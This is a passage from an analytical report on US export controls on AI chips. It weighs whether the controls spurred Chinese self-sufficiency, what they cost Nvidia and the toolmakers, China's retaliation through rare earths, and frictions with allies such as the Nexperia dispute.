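Several Chinese experts also think pressure encourages domestic development. He Hui of the research firm Omdia told the Associated Press that China "now believes in its own self-sufficiency and supply capabilities". After Huang resigned, *Nvidia CEO’s exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech* (Zhang, 2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, cited experts who said tighter American restrictions would not stop Chinese technology and could prompt more homegrown innovation. Beijing has reason to promote this message because it could persuade Washington to drop the controls. But China's costly limits on H200 imports suggest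 that officials believe at least part of it.

### Evidence that China would have done it anyway

Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the AI chip controls of October 2022. It set up the Big Fund in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, included targets for semiconductors. CXMT started with 24 billion yuan of capital in 2017, and government bodies have since invested an estimated 220 billion yuan to help it grow, according to Geopolitical Monitor. It finished its first DRAM factory in 2020. In September 2022, Beijing reportedly ordered state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027.

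The growth of the Big Fund gives a rough idea of how much changed after 2022. The first phase raised about 139 billion yuan, and the second, in 2019, raised about 204 billion, an increase of 47 percent. The third phase was 69 percent larger than the second. The fund grew faster after the controls, but it was already growing quickly before them. Local governments and private investors also put money into chips, so the fund shows only part of the change.

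A policy from before 2022 may still be a response to American pressure. Washington cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American parts in April 2018, and the company nearly collapsed. Washington then put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips in 2020. The programmes of 2014 and 2015 are therefore better evidence of what Beijing wanted on its own than anything it did after the ZTE case.

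CSIS has also replied that the backfire argument wrongly assumes Chinese strategy depends mainly on what the United States does, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher Export Controls Should Make China Tech Goals as Expensive and Complicated* (2024). CSIS argued that if Washington sold China nuclear submarines, China would copy them as fast as possible and give the technology to its own shipbuilders.

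The comparison gives a reason to withhold chipmaking tools but is less relevant to selling finished chips. A Chinese toolmaker can take a machine apart and learn from it, but Huawei could study an H200 for years and still have nowhere to manufacture it.

Chinese AI companies' choices also suggest that the controls have not yet produced a good substitute for Nvidia's chips. Leading developers still prefer Nvidia for training, and black-market buyers pay several times the normal price. Few buyers would pay that much if Huawei could supply enough chips of similar quality.

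### Why the effect is hard to measure

The controls bring Chinese chipmakers customers but take away their access to tools, memory and foreign factories. The overall effect can differ across the industry. Huawei gains customers from the controls on Nvidia but loses production because of those on HBM. The toolmaker Naura gains customers from the controls on foreign machines but has more difficulty buying precision parts.

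Measuring the overall effect would require knowing how China's industry would have developed without the controls. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the first AI chip controls, so demand for AI chips surged at almost the same time as the United States restricted them. Chinese companies also began stockpiling before new rules took effect. Other countries are poor comparisons because none has tried to build a complete chip industry on the same scale.

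Other Chinese industries offer mixed evidence. China became the world's leading maker of solar panels and batteries without a comparable foreign embargo, which suggests that it does not need one to build an industry. But its C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with Western engines, which China could still buy. This fits the idea that access to good foreign products can delay domestic ones, although aircraft engines are so hard to make that China might have needed foreign ones anyway.

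Cold War history does not settle the question either. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), an article on AI policy, cites a summary of historical studies that found no "substantial evidence" that Western controls had significant effects on Soviet technology. Historians have the same difficulty separating the effects of the controls from those of the Soviet Union's many other economic problems.

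The controls have very probably made China more determined to replace American products and sent more orders to Chinese suppliers. It is much less clear whether China will be able to make advanced AI chips sooner than it would have without the controls. At present, shortages of HBM and advanced chipmaking tools seem to hold back production more than the extra orders help it.

### What have the controls cost American companies?

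Nvidia was losing sales to the controls long before the H200. In May 2025, it told investors that the new licence requirement had stopped it from shipping $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, and that it expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. According to 凤凰网, Huang repeatedly complained that Washington had forced Nvidia to give up a $50 billion Chinese market to Huawei. At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia takes in $463 billion a year, so the full $50 billion would add about 11 percent.

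Nvidia's actual loss is probably smaller while chips are scarce. TSMC's advanced production capacity and the world's supply of HBM limit how many chips Nvidia can make, so a chip sold to China is often one that another customer would have bought. When the controls block such a sale, Nvidia loses only the difference in price and some bargaining power over its other customers.

The effect on toolmakers has been less predictable. After the October 2022 rules, Applied Materials and Lam Research each warned investors that it could lose up to about $2.5 billion of revenue in the following year. Instead, Chinese factories bought large numbers of tools for making older chips, partly because they feared further controls. China's share of Applied Materials' revenue rose from 28 percent in fiscal 2022 to 37 percent in fiscal 2024.

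ASML benefited from the same stockpiling rush. China's share of its machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to around 40 percent in 2024, but China now provides about a fifth of its total revenue. Some of the decline since 2024 would have happened anyway, because factories that had stockpiled machines needed fewer new ones. Sales figures therefore understate a rule's long-term cost in the first years after it takes effect and overstate it in the years after a stockpiling rush.

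Crosignani and colleagues offer a broader estimate. They looked at 156 American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had put on one of its lists between 2010 and 2022. Some suppliers were affected more than once, which gave 250 events. For each event, they estimated how the supplier's shares would normally have moved on each day, given the movements of the wider market. They then added up the differences between the actual and expected returns:

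CAR = Σ (actual return − expected return)

The suppliers' cumulative abnormal return (CAR) averaged -2.5 percent from 10 trading days before the announcement to 20 days after it. That was a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all of them.

The economists compared affected suppliers with similar companies that also sold to China but had no listed customers. Over the next three years, the affected companies' revenue, profits and employment fell, and banks tightened lending to them. The suppliers also became more cautious about China in general, ending 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed and forming 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones. They did not find enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to make up for this.

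Crosignani and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and the $130 billion is not an estimate of the cost of the AI chip controls. It covers listed companies of all kinds, many in telecommunications and transport, and nearly all of the period comes before the first AI chip rules. It also reflects what investors expected soon after each announcement, which may have been too pessimistic. The study is better evidence of lasting damage to ordinary suppliers that lose Chinese customers than of damage to Nvidia, which has more customers than it can serve.

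Economic models differ on whether such losses can be worthwhile in purely economic terms. *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, a Federal Reserve working paper, finds no motive for controls in a model where the government cares only about consumption. Crosignani and colleagues cite another model, by Liu and others, in which comprehensive restrictions on semiconductors could leave Americans better off. If the first result is closer to the truth, the case for the controls depends on how much weight a government gives to national security.

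### Do lost sales starve American research?

ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, argues in *Decoupling Risks* (2025) that the controls backfire because chipmakers pay for research out of revenue, so lower sales in China mean less research and eventually worse products. Using an economic model, it estimates that American companies would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year of a complete separation from the Chinese market. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* likewise warns that losing market share could undermine American competitiveness over time.

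The argument is sound for a company short of money, but Nvidia is not. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia reported $9.2 billion of operating expenses, which include research, up 57 percent from a year earlier. It paid shareholders three times that amount, $28.1 billion, through dividends and share buybacks. Nvidia could easily afford more research without any extra sales in China.

secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion and operating expenses of about $11 billion in the following quarter, which is a week longer than usual. The forecast assumes no data-centre computing sales to China. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, so it is planning for more demand.

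A wider study, CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* (2024), found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation. It looked at research spending, patents and calls with investors since 2017 at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries. Any harm might not have shown up by then, however, because patents take years to appear and many of the companies were still benefiting from Chinese stockpiling. Crosignani and colleagues also found no significant cut in capital spending at affected suppliers, even though the suppliers' profits fell.

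ITIF's argument applies better to toolmakers than to Nvidia, because toolmakers depend more on China and have Chinese competitors that would gain directly from their absence. The argument would also become stronger for all these companies if the AI boom ended. Nvidia would then have chips to spare, and sales to a large Chinese market could fund research that sales to other customers no longer supported.

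### How has China retaliated?

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of minerals. It refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, according to Global Rift's newsletter article *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, go into powerful magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China is also the main producer of gallium, which some radio and power chips need.

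| Chinese measure | Position on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| December 2024: general ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027; a ban on sales to military users remains |
| April 2025: licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| October 2025: controls on five more rare earths and on foreign products that contain Chinese ones | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

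Beijing announced the first measure the day after BIS published its December 2024 rules on memory and tools, so it was almost certainly a response to them. The US Geological Survey had estimated a month earlier that a complete ban on gallium and germanium exports could reduce American output by $3.4 billion. The April 2025 licence requirements came two days after President Trump announced new tariffs, and are better attributed to the trade war.

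China's October 2025 measures followed BIS's Affiliates Rule by ten days and copied several features of American law. They applied to some foreign products with as little as 0.1 percent Chinese rare earths by value, compared with the 25 percent threshold in the usual American *de minimis* rule. China would also have reviewed applications case by case when the materials were for chips at 14 nanometres or below, one of the thresholds BIS uses for Chinese factories.

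The retaliation worked, at least for a time. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule and Beijing suspended its October measures as part of the same trade deal. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reports that Beijing extended its suspension in November while the two governments negotiated a broader agreement. Both suspensions end on the same day. The main harm from the retaliation may therefore be the loss of controls that Washington has given up or decided not to impose, which no estimate of lost output includes.

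Chinese officials and scholars describe China's controls as defensive. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under China's commerce ministry, said the controls safeguard national security and help prevent greater international instability, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Zhou called the latest suspension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". The suspension lasts only two months, so Beijing can also threaten to restore the ban early in the new year.

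China's threat should weaken as other countries open mines and refineries, but that will take years. Using it also hurts Beijing, because customers that have lost access once will look for other suppliers, as Chinese chip buyers have done since Washington cut them off.

### Strain with allies

American and allied companies can have opposite interests when only the United States imposes a control. Crosignani and colleagues found that non-American suppliers of the listed Chinese companies increased their revenue after the American restrictions. They cite ASML, which sold more machines to Chinese companies until the Dutch government, under American pressure, restricted sales several years later. The Dutch dispute over the MATCH Act is the latest result of this conflict.

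South Korea has a different problem, because Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory factories in China. In August 2025, BIS announced that it would end the companies' open-ended permission to bring in American tools. It later approved supplies for 2026 only, which makes it harder for the companies to plan factories they expect to run for decades.

The most disruptive case for allies involved Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, is on the Entity List, and the Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would have extended the restrictions on Wingtech to Nexperia. The day after the rule appeared, the Dutch government issued an order taking control of major decisions at Nexperia, citing serious problems with its management. China then blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia packages there. Carmakers including Honda had to cut production, and production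 lines in several countries had stopped by the time the Dutch government suspended its order in November.
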